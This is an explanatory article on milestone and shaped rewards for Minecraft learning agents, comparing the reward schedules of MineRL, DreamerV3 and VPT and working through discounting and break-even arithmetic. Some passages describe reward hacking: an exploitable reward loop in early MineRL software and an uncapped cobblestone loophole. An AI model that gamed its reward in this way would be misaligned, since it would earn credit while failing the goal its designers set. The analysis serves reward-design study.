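# Milestone and shaped rewards for skill-learning agents in Minecraft, and how they go wrong

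## What is a milestone reward, and why do Minecraft agents get one?

A milestone reward is a fixed amount of reward that a learning program receives for reaching an intermediate result on a predefined list, usually once per attempt. Researchers use milestone rewards when the final goal is so far off that a program acting by trial and error would almost never reach it. In research on the video game Minecraft, that goal is usually to obtain a diamond, and the milestones are the materials and tools a player must have first, such as a log, a crafting table and a series of pickaxes.

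Minecraft places the player in a landscape of one-metre blocks. The player breaks blocks, picks up what they drop, and follows recipes to turn these materials into new items. The game has more than 350 recipes. Each new world has a different landscape, so a route from one world is no help in the next.

### What happens in an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Each attempt starts fresh and is called an episode. In the Minecraft tasks described here, an episode advances in steps of a twentieth of a second.

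The agent first receives an observation. For DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), this was a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels, a count of every item it carried, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. The agent then picks an action. The PyPI listing for *Minecraft Diamond Env*, a software package that sets up the same kind of task, names 25 actions, including turning, walking, jumping, attacking (which also breaks blocks), crafting a stick and placing a furnace. The game carries out the action, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward, which is zero at most steps.

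The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the agent earns a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Counted from the present step, the return is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, and DreamerV3 used 0.997. At that value a reward 300 steps away (15 seconds of play) counts for about 41% of its face value. A reward 10,000 steps away, a little over eight minutes, counts for less than one part in ten trillion (arithmetic).

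An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, so it has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. When a reward or setback arrives, the learning algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, give the example of drowning, where an agent goes through many steps in water before it dies, which makes it hard to learn how to deal with water.

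### From log to diamond

Diamond ore yields a diamond only when mined with an iron pickaxe or better, and a player who starts with nothing must complete a long list of prerequisites to make that pickaxe.

| Item | How the player gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Break a tree trunk, with bare hands if need be | Planks |
| Planks | Craft from logs | Sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe |
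| Sticks | Craft from planks | Handles for all three pickaxes |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks, then place nearby | Making pickaxes and the furnace |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks and sticks, at the table | Mining stone |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
| Stone pickaxe | Cobblestone and sticks, at the table | Mining iron ore |
| Furnace | Cobblestone, at the table, then place nearby | Smelting ore |
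| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | Iron ingots |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace, with fuel | Iron pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Ingots and sticks, at the table | Mining diamond ore |
| Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe | The goal |

The order is not quite fixed. Sticks can come before or after the crafting table, and the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe.

The player also needs more than one of some items. The stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones and the furnace eight, so the player needs eleven, and the iron pickaxe takes three ingots. The furnace also burns fuel, such as coal or spare wood, and coal is not among the twelve listed items. An agent that earns a reward for its first cobblestone therefore still has to learn to mine ten more with no reward for them. Hafner and colleagues point out this feature of the task.

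### The ObtainDiamond task

The standard version of the problem is ObtainDiamond, a task in MineRL, a research package that connects learning programs to Minecraft. Guss and colleagues built a contest around it at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory. The episode ends when the agent dies, obtains a diamond, or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. The agent earns a large reward for the diamond and smaller rewards for the eleven items before it, with the amounts mostly increasing along the chain.

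Diamonds exist in only a small part of the world and are two to ten times rarer than other ores. The organisers judged it "practically impossible" for an agent to obtain one by naive random exploration, so they supplied more than 60 million steps of recorded human play as well as the milestone rewards. Contestants could also use up to 8 million steps of play in the game itself, which works out to about 440 full-length episodes. No team obtained a diamond that year, although the best team reached the last item before it (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*).

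The task is fairly easy for people, but estimates of how long it takes them differ. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) say that experienced players finish within ObtainDiamond's 15-minute limit. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) put the average for experienced players at 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. By that estimate, a typical experienced player would run out of time in ObtainDiamond before getting the diamond. Later work often allows more time, and DreamerV3's episodes ran for up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Results under different time limits are not directly comparable.

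### Why a reward for the diamond alone teaches almost nothing

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for obtaining a diamond. At first it acts more or less at random. In one episode it walks into trees, looks at the sky, falls into water and receives no reward. In the next it chops a log, which is progress towards a diamond, but it still receives no reward. The learning algorithm compares returns to decide which behaviour to strengthen, and here the returns are all the same.

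Even the first item is hard to get by chance. Breaking a block requires holding down the attack key, and an agent that acts partly at random keeps releasing it. For this reason, Hafner and colleagues adopted a block-breaking setting from earlier work.

An invented example shows how quickly the odds multiply.

**Example – twelve steps, with and without payment**

A task has 12 steps that must be done in order. Once an agent has mastered the earlier steps, it finds the next one by chance in one out of ten episodes.

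If only the last step gives a reward, the agent has to complete all 12 steps by chance in a single episode to get it. The probability is (1/10)¹², so this happens about once in 10¹² episodes. At 15 minutes per episode, that is more than 28 million years of play.

If the agent gets a reward for every step, it finds the first step after about ten episodes and learns it, then needs about ten more for the second, and so on. All 12 steps take about 120 episodes, or 30 hours of play.

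The example makes generous assumptions. Each step has the same independent one-in-ten chance of success. Once the agent succeeds at a step, it never fails at it again. All 12 steps fit into one episode, however long the early ones take. An agent that earns no reward learns nothing, so it gets no help from curiosity, human recordings or any other source.

Real agents break most of these assumptions, and forgetting is the best documented case here. Scheller and colleagues trained agents to copy human play, then continued with reinforcement learning. The agents got better at the early items but much worse at the later ones, because they met the early situations far more often and the new learning overwrote their other skills. Milestone rewards did not prevent this, so the team had to add other measures.

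Succeeding once also doesn't mean an agent can succeed reliably. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to collect Minecraft diamonds from scratch without human data or a planned curriculum. It received milestone rewards, and every trained agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. That works out to at least 2,700 full-length episodes, compared with 120 in the example. By the end of training, the agents still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The example explains why rewarding each milestone can make a hopeless search feasible, but its numbers don't predict training time.

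Milestones also shorten the delay between an action and its reward. With DreamerV3's discount factor, a diamond 10,000 steps away adds practically nothing to the agent's expected return at its first tree, but a reward for collecting a log arrives within seconds.

Navigate, a simpler MineRL task, allows a direct comparison. The agent has to reach a marked block about 64 metres away, using a compass that points near it. One version gives 100 points on arrival and nothing before. The other also adds points at every step for getting closer and subtracts them for moving away. Guss and colleagues tested DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on both. It scored 0 in the first version, where people scored 100, and about 56 in the second, where people scored 164.

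The two scales differ, so the gain needs careful interpretation. From the arithmetic, the human score of 164 appears to be 100 points for arrival plus one for each of the 64 metres. An agent could therefore average 56 by walking most of the way without ever finding the block. With the extra reward, the agent clearly learned which direction to go. A second algorithm, A2C, scored about −1 even with the extra reward.

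### The kinds of reward, with an example of each

The terms overlap, and researchers do not all use them the same way. The examples come mainly from *General Information*, MineRL's task documentation.

- A skill is a short, reusable behaviour with a checkable result. Chopping a log is one, and MineRL's Treechop task trains it by giving the agent an iron axe in a forest and one point for each log.
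- A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. The first version of Navigate, with its single payment on arrival, is an example.
- A milestone reward is a fixed payment for reaching a listed intermediate result, usually once per episode. ObtainDiamond pays for the first log and ignores the second.
- A dense reward arrives often. The second version of Navigate pays or charges the agent at every step for its change in distance.
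- Shaping means adding rewards to the one that defines the task, in order to speed learning. In Navigate the task is to arrive, and the payments for getting closer are the shaping.

Milestone rewards are a form of shaping if the diamond is the real goal. They are still sparse, since an ObtainDiamond agent can receive at most 12 rewards in 18,000 steps. A claim that an agent found diamonds "from sparse rewards" therefore usually means that the agent was also rewarded for earlier milestones, such as the log and the planks.

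MineRL's ObtainDiamondDense variant rewards the agent every time it obtains a listed item. These rewards are only relatively dense, because the agent still goes long stretches without one. Frequent rewards also don't guarantee learning. In tests by Guss and colleagues on Treechop, DQN collected an average of 3.7 logs per episode, while an agent acting at random collected 3.8.

Because each milestone is rewarded only once per episode, whether a log earns a reward depends on whether the agent has already held a log in that episode. The current image doesn't show this, and neither does the current inventory if the agent has since turned the log into planks. Hafner and colleagues therefore also gave DreamerV3 the largest number of each item it had held since the episode began, which indicates the milestones it has already reached.

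### The reward and the goal

The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on, and the goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. In ObtainDiamond, the agent earns the proxy reward the first time each listed item enters its inventory, while the goal is an agent that can obtain a diamond in any world. The organisers set this goal to encourage algorithms that learn from little experience. They ruled out hand-written policies because a script could fetch diamonds without learning anything.

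An ordinary mistake in the rules can make the proxy differ from the goal. Hafner and colleagues found one such mistake by playing the game themselves. The original task ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore, but the diamond sometimes falls to the ground and the player has to pick it up, so many successful episodes ended just before the reward. The researchers removed the rule.

The reverse error, reward without success, is more troublesome. Reward hacking, also called reward gaming or specification gaming, means earning high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal. In an early case from the MineRL contest, entries reached scores that should have been out of reach because of what the *Announcement* from AIcrowd, the contest's host, calls an "easily exploitable reward loop" in old versions of the software. Since the definition requires high reward, an agent that wanders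 about and earns nothing is not reward hacking. It has failed to learn, a problem with different remedies.

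## How much does each schedule pay for each step, and what does that favour?

A reward schedule lists which items earn a reward, how much each earns, and how many times it counts. The best-known Minecraft schedules reward nearly the same items, but in very different proportions. Multiplying every amount in a schedule by ten would not change how policies rank, so the amounts matter only relative to each other.

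### Three schedules side by side

The table compares MineRL's reward amounts for ObtainDiamond with those for DreamerV3 and VPT. OpenAI trained the VPT agent first to imitate human play and then by reinforcement learning. Its target was a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks.

| Item | MineRL ObtainDiamond | DreamerV3 | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1/8 each, up to 8 |
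| Planks | 2 | 1 | 1/20 each, up to 20 |
| Stick | 4 | 1 | 1/16 each, up to 16 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1, once |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1, once |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1 | 1/11 each, up to 11 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1, once |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1, once |
| Coal | none | none | 2/5 each, up to 5 |
| Torch | none | none | 1/8 each, up to 16 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 1 | 4/3 each, up to 3 |
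| Iron ingot | 128 | 1 | 4/3 each, up to 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 1 | 4, once |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1 | 8/3 each, no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | none | none | 8 each, no limit |
| Total before the diamond (arithmetic) | 547 | 11 | 24 |
| Total with one diamond (arithmetic) | 1,571 | 12 | 26.7 |

MineRL and DreamerV3 reward the agent for each item once per episode. DreamerV3 also subtracts 0.01 for each heart lost and adds 0.01 for each heart restored.

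The first diamond accounts for 65% of the total reward in MineRL, 8% in DreamerV3 and 10% in VPT (calculated from the reward amounts). A VPT agent that collects three diamonds and crafts one diamond pickaxe earns 40 in all, including 16 for the diamonds and pickaxe. A later MineRL task keeps the 12 original rewards and adds 2,048 for a diamond shovel.

### Why the designers chose these amounts

In *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) say that each step in MineRL earns twice the reward of the one before, except the diamond, which earns four times as much. The actual list departs from this rule in two places, giving 4 for both the stick and the crafting table, and 32 for both the furnace and the stone pickaxe. The items in each pair can be obtained in either order, which may be why their rewards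 are equal.

Payments rise steeply so that agents that get close to a diamond rank above agents that reliably collect early items. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a guard against specification gaming. Under strict doubling, each payment would exceed the sum of all earlier ones. The schedule breaks that pattern because, within each of two pairs, the items pay the same. As a result, the iron pickaxe pays 256, less than the 291 for everything before it. The diamond still pays nearly twice as much as the other 11 items together.

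DreamerV3 rewards every milestone equally to make the return easy to read. Apart from a small health term, a return of 7 means the agent reached seven milestones. The designers added the health term without testing whether it helps. An agent would have to lose 100 hearts to cancel the reward for one milestone, and it can't gain reward by getting hurt and healing, because the loss and the gain offset each other.

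VPT rewards the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe, plus coal for fuel, torches for light and a few spare logs. The base reward is 1 for wooden and stone items, 2 for items that need coal, 4 for iron items and 8 for diamond items. Each base reward is then divided by the quantity a player was expected to gather. Without that division, 20 planks would earn 20 times as much as a crafting table, and the agent might keep making planks instead of the table.

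Rewarding by quantity also covers the ten cobblestones needed after the first, for which the other two schedules give nothing. The designers set no limit on rewards for diamonds or diamond pickaxes, to encourage the agent to keep mining after its first success.

The designers based these quantities on human expectations, and the trained agent rarely placed torches or burned coal. The extra rewards did no obvious harm, but they show that a designer can reward a step the agent has little use for.

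### Once per episode or every time

ObtainDiamondDense uses the same 12 reward amounts as ObtainDiamond but gives them every time the agent obtains an item, including every cobblestone, without a cap. At 16 points each, 64 cobblestones earn 1,024 points, the same as a diamond. An agent with a wooden pickaxe and enough stone can therefore match the reward for the final goal without getting past cobblestone, the sixth item in the chain.

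A person can find this loophole by reading the reward amounts, whether or not an agent learns to use it. VPT's caps would close it, since VPT gives no reward for the twelfth cobblestone. The 2021 MineRL contest offered several tasks for training but scored agents only on the version that gives each reward only once.

### Lists that do not form a single chain

Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, has 22 achievements. Some don't depend on each other, such as collecting a diamond and eating a plant, so an agent can skip one achievement and still collect most of the rest. In contrast, an ObtainDiamond agent that never learns to make a furnace can't smelt the iron it needs.

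*Craftax* (2024) extends Crafter with further levels and includes a version of the original game, Craftax-Classic. In its tests, a standard learning agent reliably completed every achievement in Craftax-Classic except collecting diamonds and eating a plant. After a billion steps, it collected diamonds fairly often but very rarely ate a plant. An agent can therefore have a high total on such a list while almost entirely lacking one of the skills.

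*CODE-SHARP* (2026) instead uses Craftax for tests in which the agent must reach milestones in a set order. The navigation test has six milestones, the crafting test five and the dungeon test eleven. The crafting test focuses on iron tools because Craftax does not guarantee diamonds on the surface level. If a world lacked what a milestone required, the agent would score lower however good its policy was.

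In Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor to DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues split the play into 20 tasks and reward the agent only for completing each one. To reach a diamond, the agent receives the tasks in a fixed sequence. The instructions therefore set the order of the steps, so the designers don't have to encode it in the relative reward amounts, as the other schedules do.

Dreamer 4's learning rule also treats large and small successes alike. It uses only the sign of the advantage, which is the difference between the agent's result and the return it had predicted. A result 1,000 points better than predicted therefore strengthens an action no more than a result one point better. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to give all tasks equal weight even if their returns differ in scale.

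### How the amounts can reverse a ranking

Under all three schedules in the table, an agent that gets further in the chain receives more reward, provided it does just as well on the earlier items. The exact amounts matter when an agent trades reliability on early items for a better chance at late ones.

**Example – a steady policy and a risky one**

Policy A obtains the first 11 items in every episode but never obtains the twelfth, a diamond. Policy B obtains all 12 items in 40% of episodes and stops at the wooden pickaxe, the fifth item, in the other 60%.

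| | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL amounts | 547 | 0.4 × 1,571 + 0.6 × 19 = 639.8 | B |
| Equal payment | 11 | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 | A |

Both policies are invented, and the scores are arithmetic from the published amounts, leaving out DreamerV3's health term.

If the goal is a diamond, B is clearly better, because A never gets one. But a schedule that rewards every step equally ranks A higher. That ranking would suit a designer who wanted a dependable supply of iron pickaxes, so we can't judge the schedule until the designer has chosen the goal.

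The completion rate at which the two policies score the same is the break-even point:

p = (S − F) / (W − F)

S is the return from the safe policy, F is the return when the risky policy fails, and W is the return when it succeeds. For MineRL, the formula gives (547 − 19) / (1,571 − 19), or about 34%. With equal rewards for every step, it gives (11 − 5) / (12 − 5), or about 86%.

With VPT's rewards, the break-even point is about 85% if success means getting one diamond, and 48% if it means getting three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe. Both figures are calculated on the assumption that the agent collects the full rewarded quantity of each item it reaches and gets no reward for coal or torches.

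A reward for the diamond alone would put the break-even point at zero, since any chance of a diamond would score higher than none. Under MineRL's steep schedule, the break-even point is still well above zero. A version of B that found diamonds in 30% of episodes would score about 485, which is less than A.

Raising the diamond reward lowers the break-even rate. If MineRL's other rewards stay the same, a break-even rate of p requires a diamond reward of 528 × (1 − p) / p. That is 4,752 points for a rate of 10% and 52,272 for a rate of 1%.

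The result also depends on how much the risky policy earns when it fails. WinOrGoHome, the winning team in the less restricted track of the 2021 contest, scored 645.55, almost the same as B. Kanervisto and colleagues report that its agent found only 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. If each of those 21 episodes earned the full 1,571 points, the other 79 would have averaged about 400, far more than B's 19 and enough to make up for the lower rate of diamonds.

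These totals leave out discounting, which is reasonable for comparing finished policies but not for explaining what drives learning. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward loses half its value for every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds. Doubling a reward therefore offsets only about 12 seconds of extra delay, and the full increase from 1 point to 1,024 offsets less than two minutes.

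VPT used a discount factor of 0.999, which lengthens the 12 seconds to about 35. According to the VPT paper, people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Even at 0.999, discounting over 10,000 actions reduces a 1,024-point diamond reward to about 0.05 points. A steep schedule can therefore rank finished agents in the intended order but still give a learning agent little reason to start looking for diamonds.

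### Using the break-even point to check a reward

A designer can make this calculation before training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend it as a general check on reward functions. The designer takes these steps:

- Choose an outcome that the agent can have for certain, often by doing nothing.
- Choose a risky alternative, and work out the return if it succeeds and if it fails.
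- Calculate the success rate at which the risky alternative is worth as much as the certain one.
- Compare that rate with the risk that the people affected would accept.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Nine gave enough information for the calculation, which compared the certain outcome of staying parked with a risky trip that either reached its destination or ended in a crash halfway.

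Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Under those seven, driving has the higher return even when a crash is certain, so there is no break-even point.

To compare the rewards with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted each break-even rate into kilometres per collision. They multiplied the length of a successful trip by p / (1 − p) + 0.5, where p is the break-even rate and 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. For example, with a 10-kilometre trip and a break-even rate of 90%, driving breaks even at 10 × (9 + 0.5) = 95 kilometres per collision.

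Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would have counted as acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach a beginner never to drive, but they object to weakening the definition of the task to prevent this. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or phasing in the full penalty as the agent improves.

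Trial and error is the more common way to set amounts. Knox and colleagues closely studied the work of ten teams. Eight described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. This can fit the reward to one learning algorithm or test setting, whereas the break-even check depends only on the reward and the chosen outcomes.

In the driving cases, the rewards allowed far too much risk. Equal payment in the Minecraft example allows too little, because it ranks a policy that never finds diamonds above one that finds them in 80% of episodes.

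### How the competitions turned rewards into scores

In 2019 and 2021, the MineRL organisers scored each submission by its average return over 100 episodes and ranked each team by its best submission.

A rare success can raise an average score a lot, even though the average counts every failure. One episode with all 12 items earns 1,571 points, which adds 15.71 to an average over 100 episodes. That is more than the seventh-placed team's entire score in the 2019 final, which Milani and colleagues report as 14.73.

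Chance also affects the ranking. Policy B needs at least 35 complete episodes out of 100 to beat A's 547. With a true completion rate of 40%, it falls short in about 13% of evaluations. If B's team could submit the same policy twice and keep the better score, its chance of losing to A would drop to about 2% (0.13 × 0.13). A scores 547 every time and gains nothing from a second attempt, so counting the best submission favours variable policies.

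The organisers scored the introductory track of a 2022 contest differently. Agents had to make a diamond shovel, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that each was scored on its highest return over 20 episodes. The organisers chose the maximum because the track was meant to introduce newcomers to the software, and they did not want to encourage people to compete in it.

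Scoring agents by their best episode nearly removes the penalty for unreliability. If the organisers had scored A and B by their best of 20 episodes, simple arithmetic shows that B would have needed a completion rate of only about 2% to match A on average under MineRL's original rewards, or about 9% under equal rewards for each step.

The same report mentions a ready-made VPT model that obtains diamonds in 20% of episodes. At that rate, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one diamond in 20 episodes. Its score would usually match that of an agent that found a diamond every time, apart from the extra reward for the shovel.

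The score and the training reward can also differ. In the less restricted 2021 track, WinOrGoHome trained its agent on its own, more elaborate reward, and the organisers scored it with the standard amounts. The main research track did not let contestants shape the reward.

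## How does paying for each skill change what an agent learns?

Rewarding each skill affects how fast an agent learns because it gives the agent feedback earlier in training, shortens the gap between an action and its reward, and changes the size of the returns the agent has to predict. If the agent never performs a skill, it never receives that skill's reward, so the reward can't change its policy.

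### Earlier feedback for exploration

An agent rewarded for its first log still has to get that log by chance, but the learning algorithm can then strengthen the actions that led to it. Once the agent collects logs reliably, it starts its search for the next item with wood already in hand.

The odds of earning a reward by chance depend heavily on the controls. VPT plays with an ordinary mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, and even when facing a tree it needs 60 attack actions in a row to get a log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance of a naive random policy doing this at (1/2)⁶⁰, less than one in 10¹⁸. They also trained a model from scratch with rewards for VPT's full list of milestones. It earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, although it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves.

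DreamerV3 did learn from scratch with milestone rewards, but its version of the game made blocks easier to break and replaced the crafting menus with single crafting actions. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the controls.

The distance to a target also affects whether an agent learns a skill, because a reward for collecting logs can't help an agent that never reaches a tree. In *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained agents on single skills, with rewards suited to each skill, and then repeated the training with the targets closer to the starting point. Success at collecting a log rose from 0% to 44%. On open plains, a random policy got only about five blocks from its starting point in 500 steps, while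 the nearest tree was usually more than 20 blocks away.

### Credit for the right actions

For credit assignment, VPT and DreamerV3 both use a value function, a predictor of the return from the present situation. At each step, the algorithm compares the prediction with what happened:

surprise = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the predicted value and r is the reward at that step. A positive surprise makes the actions before it more likely. An action k steps earlier gets a weight of (γλ)ᵏ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1, so earlier actions count less. Both agents used λ = 0.95. With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, this implies that the weight halves about every 13 steps, or two-thirds of a second.

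A reward directly reinforces only the actions taken in the last few seconds before it. Earlier actions gain credit indirectly, once the value function has learned to predict high reward from the situations they lead to.

**Example – how credit moves back from planks to a log**

An agent earns 1 point for a log and 1 point for planks. At first it makes planks only occasionally, so the value function predicts little reward for an agent holding a log.

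With practice, the agent learns to make planks about 50 steps after getting a log. At γ = 0.999, holding a log is now worth about 0.95 points. Chopping the tree earns a reward of 1 and gives the agent a log worth about another 0.95, so the chopping actions get credit for both.

If only the diamond earned a reward, this process couldn't start until the agent had found a diamond, and it would then have to work back through the whole chain. With milestones, it can start at every item the agent has reached.

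The numbers are invented, and the example ignores any later rewards.

### What a distant diamond is worth

Discounting limits how far back a reward can influence learning. At VPT's discount factor of 0.999, MineRL's 1,024 points for a diamond are worth about 0.05 to an agent 10,000 steps away (1,024 × 0.999¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰). The table shows how this calculated value grows as the agent gets closer, assuming it is certain to get the diamond.

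| Steps to the diamond | Playing time | Value at γ = 0.997 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 min 20 s | less than one billionth | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 4 min 10 s | 0.0003 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 51 | 377 |
| 0 | none | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Dreamer 4 used 0.997, as DreamerV3 did. A small change in γ makes an enormous difference over thousands of steps.

Raising the reward has much less effect. At γ = 0.999, doubling it offsets only ln 2 / (−ln γ), or about 693 steps of delay. Offsetting the full 10,000 steps takes more than 14 doublings, so the reward for a diamond would have to be about 22,000 points to be worth 1 point at that distance.

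A small reward nearby can therefore outweigh a large one far away. VPT's reward for a log is 1/8 of a point. A log 200 steps away is worth about 0.10 points now, twice as much as a 1,024-point diamond 10,000 steps away. VPT's own reward for a diamond is 8/3 points, which shrinks to about 0.0001 points over 10,000 steps.

VPT still learned to mine diamonds. The delay of 10,000 steps comes from human play, but VPT's episodes lasted only 12,000 steps in total, so the agent had to find a diamond sooner. Discounted over 2,000 steps, the 8/3 points are worth about 0.36. VPT had also learned from videos of people mining, so it didn't depend on the diamond reward to start digging.

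Discount factors are comparable only between agents that act equally often, because the discount applies per decision, not per second. An agent that chooses an action once every eight frames makes 1,250 decisions in 10,000 frames. At γ = 0.999 per decision, the 1,024-point diamond 10,000 frames away would still be worth about 293 points to it.

### The size of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of finished policies unchanged, but it can change how an agent learns. Value functions are often trained to reduce the squared error of their predictions. If the function predicts zero, a true return of 1,024 produces a correction 1,024 times as large as a return of 1 would. Large corrections can make training unstable, and a correction for one rare success can disturb many accurate predictions of small rewards.

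VPT and DreamerV3 handle this in different ways. Baker and colleagues rescaled the returns that VPT's value function had to predict, by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues divided the range of possible returns into bins, with narrow bins near zero and increasingly wide ones further out. The value function learns how likely each bin is, so the strength of a correction doesn't grow with the return. The bins follow a logarithmic scale:

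symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

On this scale, a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,024 becomes 6.93, so the ratio between them shrinks from about 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

Reward size also affects exploration. DreamerV3 gets a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied. If all the rewards were much larger, the bonus would count for less and the agent would settle on a routine sooner. To prevent this, the algorithm divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles whenever that gap is more than 1. It doesn't rescale returns when the gap is smaller, because scaling them up would also magnify random errors in the predictions.

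Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on a set of 14 tasks. The scaling of returns and the bins were among those that mattered most on average, but each technique affected performance on only some tasks.

VPT and DreamerV3 rescale all returns together, which keeps their proportions, so a diamond and a log with different rewards do not become equally attractive to the agent. Dreamer 4's policy learns only from whether a result was better or worse than predicted, not by how much.

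An early VPT experiment comes close to testing how the relative sizes of rewards affect learning. Baker and colleagues first tried a flat schedule in which a full set of diamonds earned no more than a full set of logs. After 800,000 episodes, one of their agents showed signs of smelting iron. The main run used higher rewards for later items and progressed much further. However, the researchers had also changed the learning rate and another training setting, so it's unclear whether the higher rewards helped.

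### One policy for the whole list

What an agent learns from rewards depends heavily on what it can do before they start, as VPT's main run shows. Baker and colleagues first trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. They then trained a 248-million-parameter version with reinforcement learning for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 16.8 billion frames. The run took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs.

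They used the same reward schedule from four starting points:

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost nothing |
| Imitation of general Minecraft videos | Everything up to iron ore and the furnace, but not smelting |
| The same, plus extra imitation of early-game videos | The whole chain, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game imitation, without protection against forgetting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

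The most successful agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%. Human players given the same goal and ten-minute limit did so in 57% and 15% of episodes. The humans were still far ahead at the last step, crafting a diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of episodes.

The agent that never learned to smelt would have earned 4/3 points for each iron ingot. The researchers think it was too unlikely to smelt one, even with the materials in hand, for the reward to have any effect. Extra imitation of early-game play solved this problem. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between agents might be due to chance, but the gap between four early items and a diamond pickaxe is probably too wide for chance to explain.

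Rewarding early skills can harm later ones, as the agent without protection shows. Its starting model was trained on examples of people making pickaxes and smelting iron, so it probably had some ability to do both. But the agent couldn't get rewards for those abilities until it had the right materials. While it practised chopping logs and making planks, the new learning seems to have overwritten those abilities, and progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes.

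The protection is a penalty on moving away from the imitation policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(imitation policy, current policy)

KL measures how much two policies differ in the actions they choose. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, which works out to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds. This kept the agent close to human play at first and gave it more freedom as it learned. A high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one didn't protect its skills.

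The unprotected agent also trained at a lower learning rate, because at the standard rate it could not even collect logs. The researchers tried five rates and kept the best, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

DreamerV3 learned the full list with one policy and no human examples. Hafner and colleagues ran three other algorithms on the same task for 100 million steps:

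| Algorithm | Average return |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

DreamerV3 reached about nine milestones in an average episode and PPO about five. All four algorithms had the same rewards, so the gap of about four milestones came from the choice of algorithm.

DreamerV3 also learns much of what it knows without reward. It learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will see after each action, and practises inside those predictions. In tests across 14 tasks, its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. An agent like this can learn what happens when it hits a tree before it has ever been rewarded for collecting a log.

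Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. Its single policy follows a fixed sequence of tasks towards the diamond.

Hafner and colleagues began each practice session inside the world model from a moment in the human recordings, so the agent could practise a late skill without first completing all the early ones. Half of the recordings they selected for training showed someone completing one of the 20 tasks, which gave the agent more practice at rare skills. As with VPT, a penalty kept the policy close to human behaviour.

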